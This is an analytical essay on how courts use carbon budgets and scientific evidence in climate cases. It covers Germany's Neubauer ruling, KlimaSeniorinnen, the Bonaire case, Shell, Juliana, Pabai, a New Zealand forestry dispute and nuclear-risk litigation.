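A state's fair share is the part of the global carbon budget it receives under a chosen principle of equity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) gave the relevant percentages for Germany, for example, in its climate ruling, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021). Germany had about 1.1 per cent of the world's population, produced almost 2 per cent of annual emissions, and was responsible for 4.6 per cent of all past emissions.

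If everyone alive gets an equal share of the remaining 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, Germany gets 1.1 per cent, or 1.4 billion tonnes. It emitted about 0.7 billion tonnes in 2019, so its share would last two years at that rate.

Under a principle of historical responsibility, a country's past emissions count against its share. People emitted roughly 2,640 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2025. Adding the 130 billion that remain gives 2,770 billion tonnes to share over the whole period. Germany's 1.1 per cent of that is about 30 billion tonnes. But it has emitted 4.6 per cent of the past total, or about 121 billion tonnes, so it has exceeded its share by about 91 billion.

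Grandfathering gives each country a share of the remaining carbon budget in proportion to its current emissions. Under this rule, Germany gets 2 per cent, or 2.6 billion tonnes.

| Principle | Calculation (billion tonnes) | Germany's remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 2% × 130 | 2.6 |
| Equal shares per head from 2026 | 1.1% × 130 | 1.4 |
| Equal shares per head since 1850 | 1.1% × 2,770 − 4.6% × 2,640 | −91 |

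These calculations are rough because the 4.6 per cent covers all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide, and Germany's shares of world population and emissions have changed slightly since the ruling. The starting date matters much more. Counting from 1990, when governments already knew of the danger, would produce a far smaller debt than counting from 1850.

The principle used to divide the global carbon budget affects a country's share much more than the remaining disputes among climate scientists do. A global budget of 150 billion tonnes instead of 130 billion would increase Germany's equal per-person share by about 0.2 billion tonnes. Calculating equal shares since 1850 instead of from today would reduce Germany's share by more than 90 billion tonnes.

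Grandfathering is the easiest principle for a rich state to adopt by accident. A government that applies the IPCC's global percentage cut to its own emissions is using it, because every country then keeps its present share of the total. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss women illustrated this by comparing Switzerland, where the average person emitted 4.02 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, with India, where the figure was 1.93 tonnes. If both figures fall to zero along the same curve, the average Swiss person will emit about twice as much as the average Indian until then. There is a practical case for grandfathering, since a country cannot replace its power stations and heating systems overnight, but this limits how fast the country can change and does not entitle it to the larger share.

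### Germany's 6.7 billion tonnes

That German order, usually called *Neubauer* after the activist Luisa Neubauer, contains the best-known judicial discussion of a national carbon budget. The complainants included young Germans, people living on or near the German coast, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The Act set yearly limits for each economic sector up to 2030. For later years, it only required the government to set limits by ordinance in 2025.

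The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert body, had calculated a carbon budget for Germany of 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. It used the IPCC's 2018 figures, aimed for a 67 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C, and divided the global budget among countries by population. The complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal argued for 3.465 billion tonnes, about half as much.

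The judges compared the council's budget of 6.7 billion tonnes with the Act. The Act's yearly limits up to 2030 allowed about 7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, including a little over 6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Less than 1 billion tonnes of the budget would therefore remain after 2030. At the emission levels expected for 2031, that would barely last another year, and Germany could not realistically become climate-neutral so quickly. The judges concluded that the country would almost certainly exceed the budget.

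They nevertheless found no breach on this ground. The emissions the Act allowed would nearly exhaust the budget by 2030 but not exceed it, and the budget was too uncertain to serve as an "exact numerical benchmark". The IPCC had put the global budget for a 67 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 420 billion tonnes from 2018. But it had said that uncertainty about how the climate responds to emissions could move the figure by 400 billion tonnes either way, and uncertainty about past warming by another 250 billion. Sharing the budget among countries also required a choice of principle that the German constitution does not settle. The Act's temperature goal, "well below" 2°C and preferably 1.5°C, was also a range, so Germany might still stay within its share if it aimed for slightly more than 1.75°C.

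The federal government had wanted the judges to draw no conclusions from the estimates at all. They refused, because the true budget could as easily be smaller than 6.7 billion tonnes as larger, and exceeding it might cause irreversible damage. In such a case, the constitution requires parliament to take account even of indications of serious harm, provided they are sufficiently reliable. Germany also could not escape its obligations by arguing that nobody can determine its exact share.

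The complainants won on a different argument, that the Act of 2019 already affected their freedom in the 2030s. The constitution obliges the state to make the country climate neutral, and almost everything people do, from heating a home to travelling to work, still causes some emissions. The more Germany emits before 2030, the less it can emit afterwards, and the state might then have to restrict people's lives severely and at short notice. To justify this effect on their freedom, parliament had to make sure that the country prepared in time. The judges held that the provision for an ordinance in 2025 was not enough. Businesses and households needed to know well in advance how emissions would fall after 2030, and parliament itself had to set the amounts or at least the criteria for them. The judges gave it until the end of 2022 to do so.

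This reasoning depends on only a rough estimate of the budget. If Germany's share were several billion tonnes larger than the council thought, the country would still have to begin the transition in good time. But the reasoning does depend on the scientific finding that emissions accumulate, since otherwise a generous limit in 2025 would be no reason for a harsh one in 2035. The judges rejected 6.7 billion tonnes as a ceiling but used it to show how large the burden after 2030 could become.

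Buser argues in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* that the order was innovative but rather limited, and attributes its limits to uncertainty about the national budget. That seems right in law, since the 55 per cent target for 2030 survived, but the political result was larger. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045, although the court had ordered changes only for the years after 2030.

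### South Korea's missing years

On 29 August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court also struck down a climate law because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The claimants included teenage activists and small children, one of whom had not yet been born when the lawyers filed the complaint. The law required a cut in emissions of at least 35 per cent from 2018 levels by 2030, which the government had raised to 40 per cent by decree, and carbon neutrality by 2050.

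The judges let the 2030 target stand but held unanimously that the lack of quantitative targets for the following nineteen years was unconstitutional. They gave parliament until 28 February 2026 to set them. Unlike the German judges, they relied on the state's duty to protect its people. They reasoned that without those targets, the law could not guarantee gradual and continuous emissions cuts and would shift an excessive burden to the future. They also held, as the German judges had, that parliament had to settle the essentials itself.

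The court did not need a national carbon budget to find the nineteen-year gap, because it was clear from the text of the statute. The 2030 target was harder to challenge, because the claimants had to show that a 40 per cent cut was too small, and the judges did not treat any single calculation of Korea's share as decisive. Five of the nine judges objected that the government's plan compared gross emissions in 2018 with net emissions in 2030, which makes the cut look bigger because net emissions subtract what forests and other sinks absorb. They were one vote short of the six the court needs to declare a measure unconstitutional.

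### "Through a carbon budget or otherwise"

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, decided on 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights came closer to making a carbon budget compulsory. It held that states must set a timeline for carbon neutrality and an overall remaining carbon budget for the same period, "or another equivalent method of quantification". They must also set interim targets, keep them up to date and show that they are meeting them.

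Switzerland had no carbon budget. It told the judges that there was no established method for calculating one and that its climate policy was similar to having one, since anyone could add up the emissions its targets allowed. The judges rejected both points. They found the reasoning in *Neubauer* convincing on the first, and on the second they doubted that a country could have an effective set of climate rules without quantifying its emission limits, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". They counted the lack of quantified limits among the "critical lacunae" in Swiss law that together breached Article 8.

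The judges also considered how much Switzerland would emit under its targets. According to an expert report, the country would use 0.2073 per cent of the remaining global carbon budget, although it has only 0.1099 per cent of the world's population. The judges noted that this was more than Switzerland would get even if the budget were divided equally per person.

Lawyers disagree about how much freedom the judgment leaves states. The law professor Chris Hilson argues that they have a wide margin of appreciation in setting their carbon budgets. On his account, a budget can be either a share of the global total or a cap that helps a country reach a target it has already chosen, as in the United Kingdom. A state that sets such a cap has arguably quantified its emissions as the Court required.

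Andrew Jackson and Orla Kelleher take the opposite view in Verfassungsblog's *Quantifying Fair Share Carbon Budgets* (2025). They argue that a budget is always an aim in itself, so the reduced margin for aims should apply. A target compares emissions in two years and leaves open what happens in between. Suppose a country must cut its emissions from 100 million tonnes a year to 50 million over ten years. If it cuts them in a straight line, it emits about 750 million tonnes in total. If it waits until the last year, it emits nearly 1,000 million, and if it acts at once, it emits little more than 500 million. All three meet the target, but acting at once adds only about half as much to global warming as waiting. Jackson and Kelleher give the example of Ireland, whose climate law requires a 51 per cent cut between 2018 and 2030, a target compatible with very different budgets.

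Jackson and Kelleher have the stronger argument about climate science, because temperature depends on total emissions. The law is less clear. The words "or otherwise" must leave some choice, and the Court did not have to decide whether a weak overall limit would be enough, because Switzerland had not set one at all. It seems safest to conclude that a state must produce a total, relate it to the global budget and explain the principle it used to determine its share. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the Court's judgments, has asked Switzerland to show that its method relies on this kind of quantification. Nobody yet knows how the Court would treat a government that sets a generous total and explains it poorly.

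### Bonaire and the duty to justify

On 28 January 2026, the District Court in The Hague ruled in a case that Greenpeace brought over the effects of climate change on Bonaire. Greenpeace had asked the court to order the Netherlands to reach net zero by 2030, counting emission cuts the country pays for abroad, and net zero on its own territory by 2040. Greenpeace also asked for a national carbon budget and an explanation of why that budget was fair.

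The judges began with the IPCC's figure of a 43 per cent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2030, which governments had recognised as necessary at the 2022 climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh. The Dutch target for 2030 was a 55 per cent cut, but from 1990 levels, so it was not necessarily stricter. A country whose emissions fell by a quarter between 1990 and 2019 can meet a 55 per cent target by cutting emissions 40 per cent from their 2019 level.

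According to Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), the judges treated the 43 per cent cut as an interim target that binds developed countries. De Jong and van Asselt object that the conference decision was not legally binding and that the judges did not explain how it could create such an obligation. This is a good objection, and it recalls the dispute over the climate resolutions in *Urgenda*. But the judges relied on the figure less than this account suggests. They used it as a reason to demand an explanation from the government. They found "strong indications" that Dutch and EU targets fell below the minimum for developed countries, and noted that the state's arguments could not rule this out. They did not order a 43 per cent cut or hold that one would be enough.

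The Dutch state had not explained why it was fair for the country's emissions per person to be well above the global average budget per person. Its targets relied on grandfathering. It had no interim targets for the years between 2030 and 2050 and no clear figure for how much the country could still emit, and it would probably miss its existing targets. The judges found that the state had breached Article 8. They also found that it had breached the ban on discrimination in Article 14 by protecting the people of Bonaire less well than those in the European part of the country.

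The Dutch court refused to set a target itself, and Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights* (2026) notes that the order prescribes no specific figures. The state must put binding interim targets for the whole economy into national law within eighteen months, by late July 2027. It must also disclose how much the country may still emit, according to Wijn & Stael's *ESG litigation under the WAMCA*, and have a plan by 2030 for adapting Bonaire to climate change.

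This remedy is a justification duty. It requires a government to explain and quantify why its policy is adequate, but the court does not set the adequate level. *Urgenda* partly applied the same idea, since the Dutch state lost because it could not justify cutting emissions by less than 25 per cent. But the judges in that case could use the 25 per cent figure when the state's explanation failed. In the Bonaire case they had no agreed national figure, so they ordered the government to work one out.

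That makes the remedy suitable for cases in which the science supports a direction but no precise minimum. It also answers some complaints about judges making policy. De Jong and van Asselt suggest that the judges had these complaints in mind, along with the risk that the government would not comply. The remedy's weakness is enforcement. If Greenpeace thinks the new targets are too low, it can go back to court, and the judges would have to decide whether the government's reasons are good enough. They have given little guidance on which principles of fairness would count. They also could not impose a percentage in enforcement proceedings, because they dismissed that part of Greenpeace's claim. In theory, a government could keep producing well-written explanations for inadequate targets, and emissions would continue during each round in court.

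The state has appealed, but the order took effect at once. The appeal court declined to suspend it in November 2026. The court did allow the government to leave out aviation and shipping, because Greenpeace had never asked for targets covering them, according to Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026). Greenpeace considers the EU's own 55 per cent target legally enforceable against the Netherlands, and the state disagrees. On 4 December, the government wrote to parliament about the ruling and the next steps in the appeal, according to 1848.nl's *Klimaatzaak Bonaire* (2026).

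Disclosure of the remaining emissions is already disputed. In September, a member of parliament questioned the climate minister about the government's failure to comply with the ruling and asked about its deadline for disclosing them. In *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Teunissen*, Van Veldhoven-van der Meer (2026) agreed that the state must obey court orders and that this one was urgent.

### When a fair share has run out

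A serious difficulty with national budgets is that many rich countries have already used theirs up. The European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, which advises the EU, calculated in 2023 that equal shares per head would give the EU at most 27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020. Most of the other principles it considered gave the EU a negative budget. The fastest cuts the board thought feasible inside the EU were 95 per cent by 2040. Even with these cuts, the EU's emissions would exceed its equal share by at least 12 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, and its share under a principle based on ability to pay by 137 billion.

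A court cannot sensibly order a government to stay within a carbon budget if no feasible policy can do so. A government might even argue that a standard nobody can meet is not a legal standard.

The board answered that the EU should cut emissions at home as fast as it can and pay for cuts elsewhere to make up the difference. This would let the EU meet the part of its duty that it cannot meet at home, but it would be expensive. It also relies on other countries having cheap reductions to sell, and in *Neubauer* the German judges expected strong competition for them. Jackson and Kelleher argue that a country should calculate its fair share even after using it up, because the calculation shows the size of its "carbon debt", for which courts may one day hold it to account. They admit that repaying the debt would be difficult, since a country would have to remove more carbon dioxide from the air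 than it emits. Even on optimistic assumptions, the world could reverse only about 0.05°C of warming per decade this way, and sea levels would take centuries or longer to respond.

The same problem is about to arise for the world as a whole. By the time the Dutch targets fall due in July 2027, people will have emitted about half of the 130 billion tonnes that remained at the start of 2026. The UN Environment Programme now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Scientists can still calculate budgets for higher limits. IGCC's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2026* (2026), a briefing for policymakers, estimates that the budget for 1.7°C could last about twelve years. But governments agreed on 1.5°C, and a state that switches to 1.7°C because it missed the lower limit is excusing its own failure. The German judges anticipated something like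 this and held that parliament would have to justify any move to a weaker climate goal, unless new research showed that warming was less harmful than scientists had feared.

Even after a country has exhausted its carbon budget, a court can still use the budget to require the government to explain how far it exceeds its share, why it cannot cut emissions faster and what it will do about the excess. But the budget is then less useful for telling a good policy from a bad one, because every feasible policy exceeds it. Judges would have to ask whether the country is cutting as fast as it can. They would hear mainly from engineers and economists, whose answers depend heavily on how much the country is willing to spend.

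### Who chooses the principle?

As critics also point out, the choice of an equity principle is not scientific. The German judges accepted that their constitution does not lay down a formula for the state's contribution, but they added that the state may not choose it arbitrarily and that international law gives some guidance, notably the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Under this principle, all states must act on climate change, but those that have contributed more to it or have greater means must do more.

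Judges can avoid choosing a principle for dividing the carbon budget among countries when a country's policy exceeds its share under every reasonable one. The European Court's remark that Switzerland would use more than "even" an equal share per head reflects this reasoning, and the Dutch courts took a similar approach in *Urgenda*. This reasoning is of little help against a country whose policy passes under some reasonable principles and fails under others.

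The approach also depends on which principles count as reasonable. Equal shares per person are the most generous option for Switzerland only if grandfathering is excluded. The EU's advisory board excluded grandfathering because it did not consider it a standard of equity, and the judges in the Bonaire case counted it against the state. There are good moral and legal grounds for rejecting grandfathering, but governments have never agreed to reject it as they agreed on 1.5°C.

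## Why has well-established climate science sometimes not been enough?

Claimants can lose a climate case even when nobody seriously disputes the science. Sometimes this is because there is no agreement on how to divide the work of cutting emissions, and sometimes because the law gives the judge no duty to enforce or no power to help. Both problems appear in four cases from the Netherlands, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, in all of which the judges accepted what the scientific evidence showed about the danger. Only the American case claims that a state violated constitutional rights. The Dutch case is against an oil company, the Australian one is a negligence claim, and the New Zealand one concerns the methods of an official adviser.

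### Shell and the global 45 per cent

In 2021, the District Court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45 per cent between 2019 and 2030. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental organisation, had brought the case with six others. Shell won on appeal on 12 November 2024, but in *Shell plc v. Milieudefensie* (2024) the Hague Court of Appeal agreed with the claimants on most points of principle. It held that protection from dangerous climate change is a human right, and that this right helps determine what Dutch law expects of a careful company. It also held that companies like Shell, which have contributed greatly to the problem and can help solve it, must limit their emissions even where no regulation requires it.

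The judges then asked how much Shell had to cut. For emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys, they found no threat of a breach. Shell had set itself a target slightly stricter than 45 per cent and was well on the way to meeting it. But Milieudefensie estimates that these emissions are only 5 per cent of Shell's total. The rest are mainly "scope 3" emissions, which come largely from customers burning the fuel Shell sells.

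The judges accepted a broad consensus that the world must cut emissions by a net 45 per cent by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. This is a global average, so some countries, industries and companies will have to cut more than others. The judges gave the example of a company that stops burning coal and buys gas from Shell. Because Shell does not sell coal, its scope 3 emissions rise, but world emissions may fall because gas does less damage than coal. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected emissions to fall at different speeds across sectors, by about 40 per cent in buildings between 2022 and 2030 but only about 25 per cent in transport. The global average would suit Shell only if its products and customers resembled those of the world as a whole, and Milieudefensie had not disputed that they differ.

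The judges also looked for a narrower standard, for oil and gas alone. The parties offered figures from the IEA, the UN Environment Programme and the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, among others:

| Source | Cut in oil by 2030 | Cut in gas by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| IEA, 2023 | 28% | 23% |
| UN Environment Programme, 2021 (Milieudefensie's calculation) | 36% | 28% |
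| Tyndall Centre, richest producing countries | 74% | 74% |
| Tyndall Centre, poorest producing countries | 14% | 14% |

Some of these figures measure production and others measure emissions, so they are hard to compare. Milieudefensie recalculated the experts' figures from a common starting year and still got ranges of 28.5 to 51.7 per cent for oil and 30.1 to 50.5 per cent for gas. The judges declined to adopt the IEA's numbers, which did not come from either side's experts, because the IEA had never meant them as a legal standard for one company and had changed them within two years.

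In *Urgenda*, the Dutch courts also had a range and ordered the lowest figure in it. Milieudefensie's fallback claim was for a 25 per cent cut, which is below its entire recalculated range. The judges rejected this claim along with the others and gave little separate explanation. The best defence of their decision is probably that 25 per cent was not a safe minimum, since Shell disputed the recalculation and both IEA figures for gas are lower than 25 per cent. Governments had also endorsed the *Urgenda* range for years, but they had never endorsed one for oil companies.

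Milieudefensie could not use the precautionary principle to establish a standard for Shell either. The judges said that the principle deals with uncertainty about the consequences of an action, such as emitting carbon dioxide. Here the uncertainty was about which standard applied to Shell, and they would not resolve it at the expense of a private party. This seems right, and it means that courts in other cases can use the principle to reject doubts about the danger as an excuse, but not to determine how large the defendant's share is.

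Another reason the judges refused the order was that it might not reduce emissions. About two thirds of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could comply by reselling less, but other traders would probably take over the business. The claimants replied that Shell's trading arm is hard to replace, but this did not persuade the judges.

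The case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing on 22 May 2026. According to Shell (2026), the Supreme Court will review whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons. Milieudefensie says the steps after the hearing are a last exchange of written arguments, an independent advisory opinion and the ruling. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts the opinion for late 2026 or early 2027 and the judgment for the second or third quarter of 2027.

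### Juliana and the limits of judicial power

The American claimants in *Juliana* had a scientific figure for the level of protection they sought. Twenty-one young people, an environmental organisation and a representative of future generations sued the federal government in 2015. They claimed that the constitutional guarantee of due process, which protects life and liberty, includes a right to "a climate system capable of sustaining human life". The U.S. Department of Justice's *In re United States* (2018) quotes their request that the government swiftly phase out carbon dioxide emissions, take whatever other action was needed to reduce the atmospheric concentration to 350 parts per million (ppm) by 2100, and draw up and carry out a national plan for doing so. The concentration was over 410 ppm by the time of the appeal ruling.

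In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case by two votes to one. The government had disputed few of the facts, and the majority called the claimants' evidence compelling. A claimant in an American federal court must show an injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a court order would help. The judges found enough evidence of the first two. One claimant said water scarcity had forced her to leave her home on the Navajo Reservation, and another had repeatedly evacuated his house because of floods. The United States had produced more than a quarter of world emissions between 1850 and 2012, and federal leases and subsidies had increased those emissions.

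The claimants failed on the last requirement. The majority doubted that any order would do enough to reduce the claimants' injuries, and held that the order they wanted was also beyond a court's power. Someone would have to decide how fast to replace the country's energy system, at what cost and by what means, and judges would then have to supervise the results for decades. The majority was willing to assume the experts were right about 350 ppm, but the experts had not shown how a court could achieve that level except by telling the government to make a plan.

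A figure of 350 ppm indicates the level of protection but not the American share of the work needed to reach it. The United States cannot set the concentration of carbon dioxide in the world's atmosphere by itself, and a court would need to know whether the country's part should follow its current emissions, about 15 per cent of the total, or its much larger historical ones. The order sought in *Juliana* contained no percentage for American emissions, whereas the Dutch order in *Urgenda* set a percentage for Dutch emissions and left the choice of measures to the government. A percentage probably would not have saved *Juliana*, since the majority would still have objected to supervising national energy policy.

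Judge Josephine Staton dissented, comparing the government to one that shuts down the country's only defences as an asteroid approaches (quoted in Legal Planet's *Deciding a Climate Case in the Shadow of the Supreme Court*, 2020). She argued that the Constitution does not let a government knowingly destroy the nation. She set the legal standard at the amount of emissions that would devastate the country beyond repair, which scientific evidence could establish. She reasoned that slowing climate change would already help the claimants, so judges did not have to solve it. She also pointed out that American courts had supervised school desegregation for decades, although nobody knew at the start exactly how it would be done.

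The comparison with schools is a strong answer to the complaint about supervision. But her standard is hard to apply, because scientists have identified several tipping points in the climate system, with different and uncertain thresholds. A judge would have to decide which of them counts as the devastation of a country. Her standard would also protect the claimants much less than the 350 ppm they wanted.

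The claimants later dropped the request for a plan and asked mainly for a declaration of their rights. The Ninth Circuit ordered the case dismissed in 2024, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

### Is 350 ppm more scientific than 1.5°C?

Most climate claimants elsewhere have relied on the Paris Agreement's temperature limits. *The Injustice of 1.5°C–2°C* (Rodgers, Sancken and Marlow, 2022) argues that this is a mistake and that courts should instead use a limit of 350 ppm of atmospheric CO2. Rodgers works for Our Children's Trust, the organisation behind *Juliana*, so the article partly defends her side's strategy.

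The IPCC never recommended the Paris Agreement's temperature limits of 1.5°C and 2°C. In the 1970s, the economist William Nordhaus remarked that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. In 1990, an international working group proposed two possible limits, 1°C and 2°C, and warned that the risk of grave damage would rise rapidly above 2°C. Governments later settled on 2°C and then added 1.5°C as a compromise. If judges treat these limits as the measure of human rights, diplomats end up deciding the rights of people whose homes will not survive 1.5°C of warming.

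The alternative starts from the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet receives from the sun and the energy it sends back into space. The planet warms as long as it receives more than it sends back. Carbon dioxide holds heat back, so a lower concentration lets more energy escape. In a study that Rodgers and colleagues cite, the climate scientists Karina von Schuckmann, James Hansen and others put the imbalance at 0.87 watts per square metre. Removing it would require the carbon dioxide concentration to fall by 57 ± 8 ppm, from 410 to 353 ppm. If the concentration returned to 350 ppm by 2100, warming would peak at about 1.3°C mid-century and then fall to about 1°C. The Dutch Supreme Court, by contrast, associated 1.5°C with a concentration of 430 ppm.

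Their account of where 1.5°C came from is convincing, and the International Court of Justice also treated the limit as one governments had agreed. But 350 ppm is less purely scientific than they suggest. Physicists can calculate the concentration at which the Earth would stop gaining heat, but they cannot show that people have a right to it, that 2100 is the right deadline, or that a judge should accept 1°C of warming and reject 1.5°C. The claimants' own experts treated 350 ppm as provisional rather than as a natural boundary. Hansen called it an initial target, and the ice sheet specialist Eric Rignot called it an interim step on the way back to pre-industrial levels.

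The figure also changes over time. The energy imbalance roughly doubled between 2005 and 2019, and a larger imbalance requires a larger fall in carbon dioxide. Human-induced warming is already close to 1.3°C and still rising, so a peak at that level is probably no longer achievable.

A 350 ppm standard is also legally weak in Europe because Dutch and Belgian judges relied on figures with both scientific and political support, and governments have never endorsed 350 ppm. A standard free of political compromise might appeal more to American judges, who tend to value the IPCC for its neutrality. In *Juliana*, however, the majority did not object to the number's source, so a better number would not have changed the result.

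Rodgers and colleagues also reply to the argument that courts have no manageable standard for such cases. They point out that American judges routinely apply much vaguer tests to other constitutional claims, such as whether an official's behaviour "shocks the conscience". This is a fair point about whether a judge can find a violation, but a weaker answer to the majority's worry about what the judge should order afterwards.

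### Pabai and the law of negligence

Pabai Pabai and Paul Kabai come from Boigu and Saibai, two low-lying Australian islands in the Torres Strait. In 2021, they sued the Australian government on behalf of Torres Strait Islanders. *Pabai v. Commonwealth of Australia* is a negligence claim, so they had to show a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting damage. Australia has no national charter of rights they could have used. They argued that the government had a duty to set emissions targets in line with the best available science and a duty to protect the islands from the sea.

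Justice Michael Wigney of the Federal Court dismissed the Torres Strait Islanders' claim on 15 July 2025, although he accepted much of their evidence. He found that climate change was already doing serious damage to the islands. He also found that the Australian government had given no real consideration to what the science required of the country when it set its emissions targets in 2015, 2020 and 2021. At the time, Australia planned to cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. A new government raised this to 43 per cent in 2022, and the judge found that it had paid at least some attention to the science.

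None of this helped the claimants, because the judge held that the government owed them no duty of care when it set targets. Governments weigh economic, social and diplomatic considerations as well as scientific ones when they choose a target. In Australian negligence law, such decisions are core policy, and courts do not assess whether they were reasonable. The evidence on what Australia should have done was therefore irrelevant, however good it was.

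Causation was another obstacle for the islanders, and the science made it harder to prove. If a country's weak targets lead it to emit an extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, global warming increases by less than a two-thousandth of a degree. The judge found that the claimants had not proved that such a small effect caused their losses. The Dutch Supreme Court answered the same argument in *Urgenda* by asking whether the state was doing its part. A court can ask this in a human rights case because it is judging the state's conduct, but a claimant in negligence normally has to prove that the conduct caused a particular loss.

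The finding that ministers had ignored the science would probably have mattered much more if the government had a legal duty to justify its target, as in the Bonaire case. A government that never considered what the science required can hardly explain why its target is adequate. In *Pabai*, the judge could criticise the government for ignoring the science but had no legal rule under which to hold it liable.

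### New Zealand's forests

The New Zealand case shows that two sides can accept the same IPCC figures and still disagree about what they mean for one country. In 2021, the Climate Change Commission, an independent body, published its advice to the government on national emissions budgets and on New Zealand's pledge under the Paris Agreement. Lawyers for Climate Action NZ then asked the High Court to review that advice, in a claim about the Commission's duties under the country's climate legislation.

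One of the main disputes was about forests, which lower a country's net emissions but not its gross emissions. The IPCC's pathways show the percentages by which global net carbon dioxide emissions have to fall between 2010 and 2030. The Commission applied those percentages to New Zealand's gross emissions in 2010 and used the result as a level for net emissions in 2030.

The effect is large in a heavily forested country. Suppose a country emits 35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and its forests absorb 25 million, leaving net emissions of 10 million. A 50 per cent cut from the gross figure allows net emissions of 17.5 million tonnes in 2030, but the same cut from the net figure allows only 5 million. In the first case, net emissions could rise by three quarters while the government reports that it has halved them.

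The lawyers' group called this a plain error. The Commission said the choice was deliberate, because the carbon that plantation forests absorb rises and falls with planting and harvesting, so a single year's net figure is a poor starting point. Justice Jillian Mallon dismissed the claim in November 2022. She treated the choice of method as a matter of expert judgment and was reluctant to replace the Commission's view with her own. She also held that the legislation did not require the country's budgets to match the IPCC's global pathways. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2025.

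Her deference is understandable, because the IPCC does not say how to apply a global pathway to one country, and a judge is badly placed to invent a method. Still, the method made the task look much easier, which is uncomfortable. Five of the nine judges on South Korea's Constitutional Court objected to a similar comparison of gross and net emissions, so courts need not treat the question as too technical. The courts may have differed partly because the government being sued chose the method in South Korea, while in New Zealand the choice was made by an expert body that parliament had set up to give independent advice. Claimants often use expert bodies' figures against governments, but when an expert body is the defendant, its authority makes courts less likely to question its figures.

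### What better science could have changed

Scientists had established that the danger is real so well that none of the four defendants gained much by contesting it. But scientists could say how much protection is needed only once someone had chosen an aim. Milieudefensie's three demands against Shell illustrate this. The demand for a 45 per cent cut in emissions assumed an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, while the fallback figures of 35 and 25 per cent came from energy scenarios that keep warming below 2°C and reach zero emissions in 2060 and 2070. Each figure had a scientific basis, but choosing among them meant deciding how much warming and risk to accept.

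Climate science alone cannot determine how much a single defendant should cut, because that also depends on a choice about fairness. The Tyndall Centre proposes that the richest oil- and gas-producing countries cut output by 74 per cent by 2030 and the poorest by 14 per cent, because rich countries can better afford the change. The Hague judges accepted that rich countries should move faster, but found the idea of equity too general to determine a percentage for Shell.

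More research might help a future claimant against an oil company. The Hague judges said it was conceivable that scientists would agree on a reduction standard for a company like Shell, and they searched the reports for one. If the figures for oil and gas converged and stayed stable for some years, a court following this reasoning would have much weaker grounds for refusing an order, though it would still have to address the problem of resale. In New Zealand, parliament could settle the dispute about forests by writing the method into law.

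The claimants in *Juliana* and *Pabai* needed legal changes that scientists cannot make. In *Juliana*, an American court would have to take a broader view of the orders it may give. In *Pabai*, an Australian court would have to recognise a duty of care in setting national policy, or parliament would have to create one.

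## How have courts handled grave risks that science could not quantify?

In climate cases, judges can usually consult the IPCC on how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. People have also gone to court over nuclear reactors, weapons tests, toxic waste and a particle accelerator, where scientists disagreed about the danger or could not quantify it. Some courts dismissed these claims because the claimants had not shown a concrete danger. Others relied on the precautionary principle and held that the state had to act despite the uncertainty. A few judged whether the state or a company had met a safety standard that a law, a regulator or an expert committee had already set.

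Most of these hazards come from a single site or region in one country, so the judges did not have to work out a state's share of a worldwide effort. They mainly had to decide whether the danger was real and how much protection the state owed.

### Nuclear risks and the demand for a concrete danger

In 1991, the operator of Beznau II, a Swiss nuclear reactor, applied to extend its operating licence indefinitely. The government received more than 18,400 objections, nearly all of them photocopies. The objectors attached a report by the Institute for Applied Ecology in Darmstadt and argued that the reactor had serious, irreparable construction defects. The government relied instead on its own safety inspectorate and on a probabilistic analysis indicating that an accident was unlikely. It rejected the objections and granted a licence until the end of 2004. Swiss law did not allow the objectors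 to appeal this decision to a court.

In *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), local residents complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they could not challenge a nuclear reactor's licence in court. They relied mainly on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees access to a court in disputes over civil rights, and did not ask the Court to rule on the reactor's safety. They lost by twelve votes to five. The majority held that Article 6 did not apply because the residents had not shown that the reactor exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all", imminent, so the link between the licence and their rights was too remote. The majority added that each state should decide through its democratic processes how to regulate nuclear power.

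The residents had argued that a serious risk should be enough to get a court to examine a reactor's licence, even if closing the reactor required more. The five dissenting judges added that it is "virtually impossible to prove imminent danger" from an inherently dangerous installation, since nobody foresaw the catastrophes that had already happened elsewhere. This objection is powerful because a hearing comes too late to protect the neighbours once an accident is imminent, so the test excludes almost every claim about a rare disaster. The majority's best defence is that the residents' arguments applied to all nuclear power stations, so a court that accepted them would have been ruling on national energy policy.

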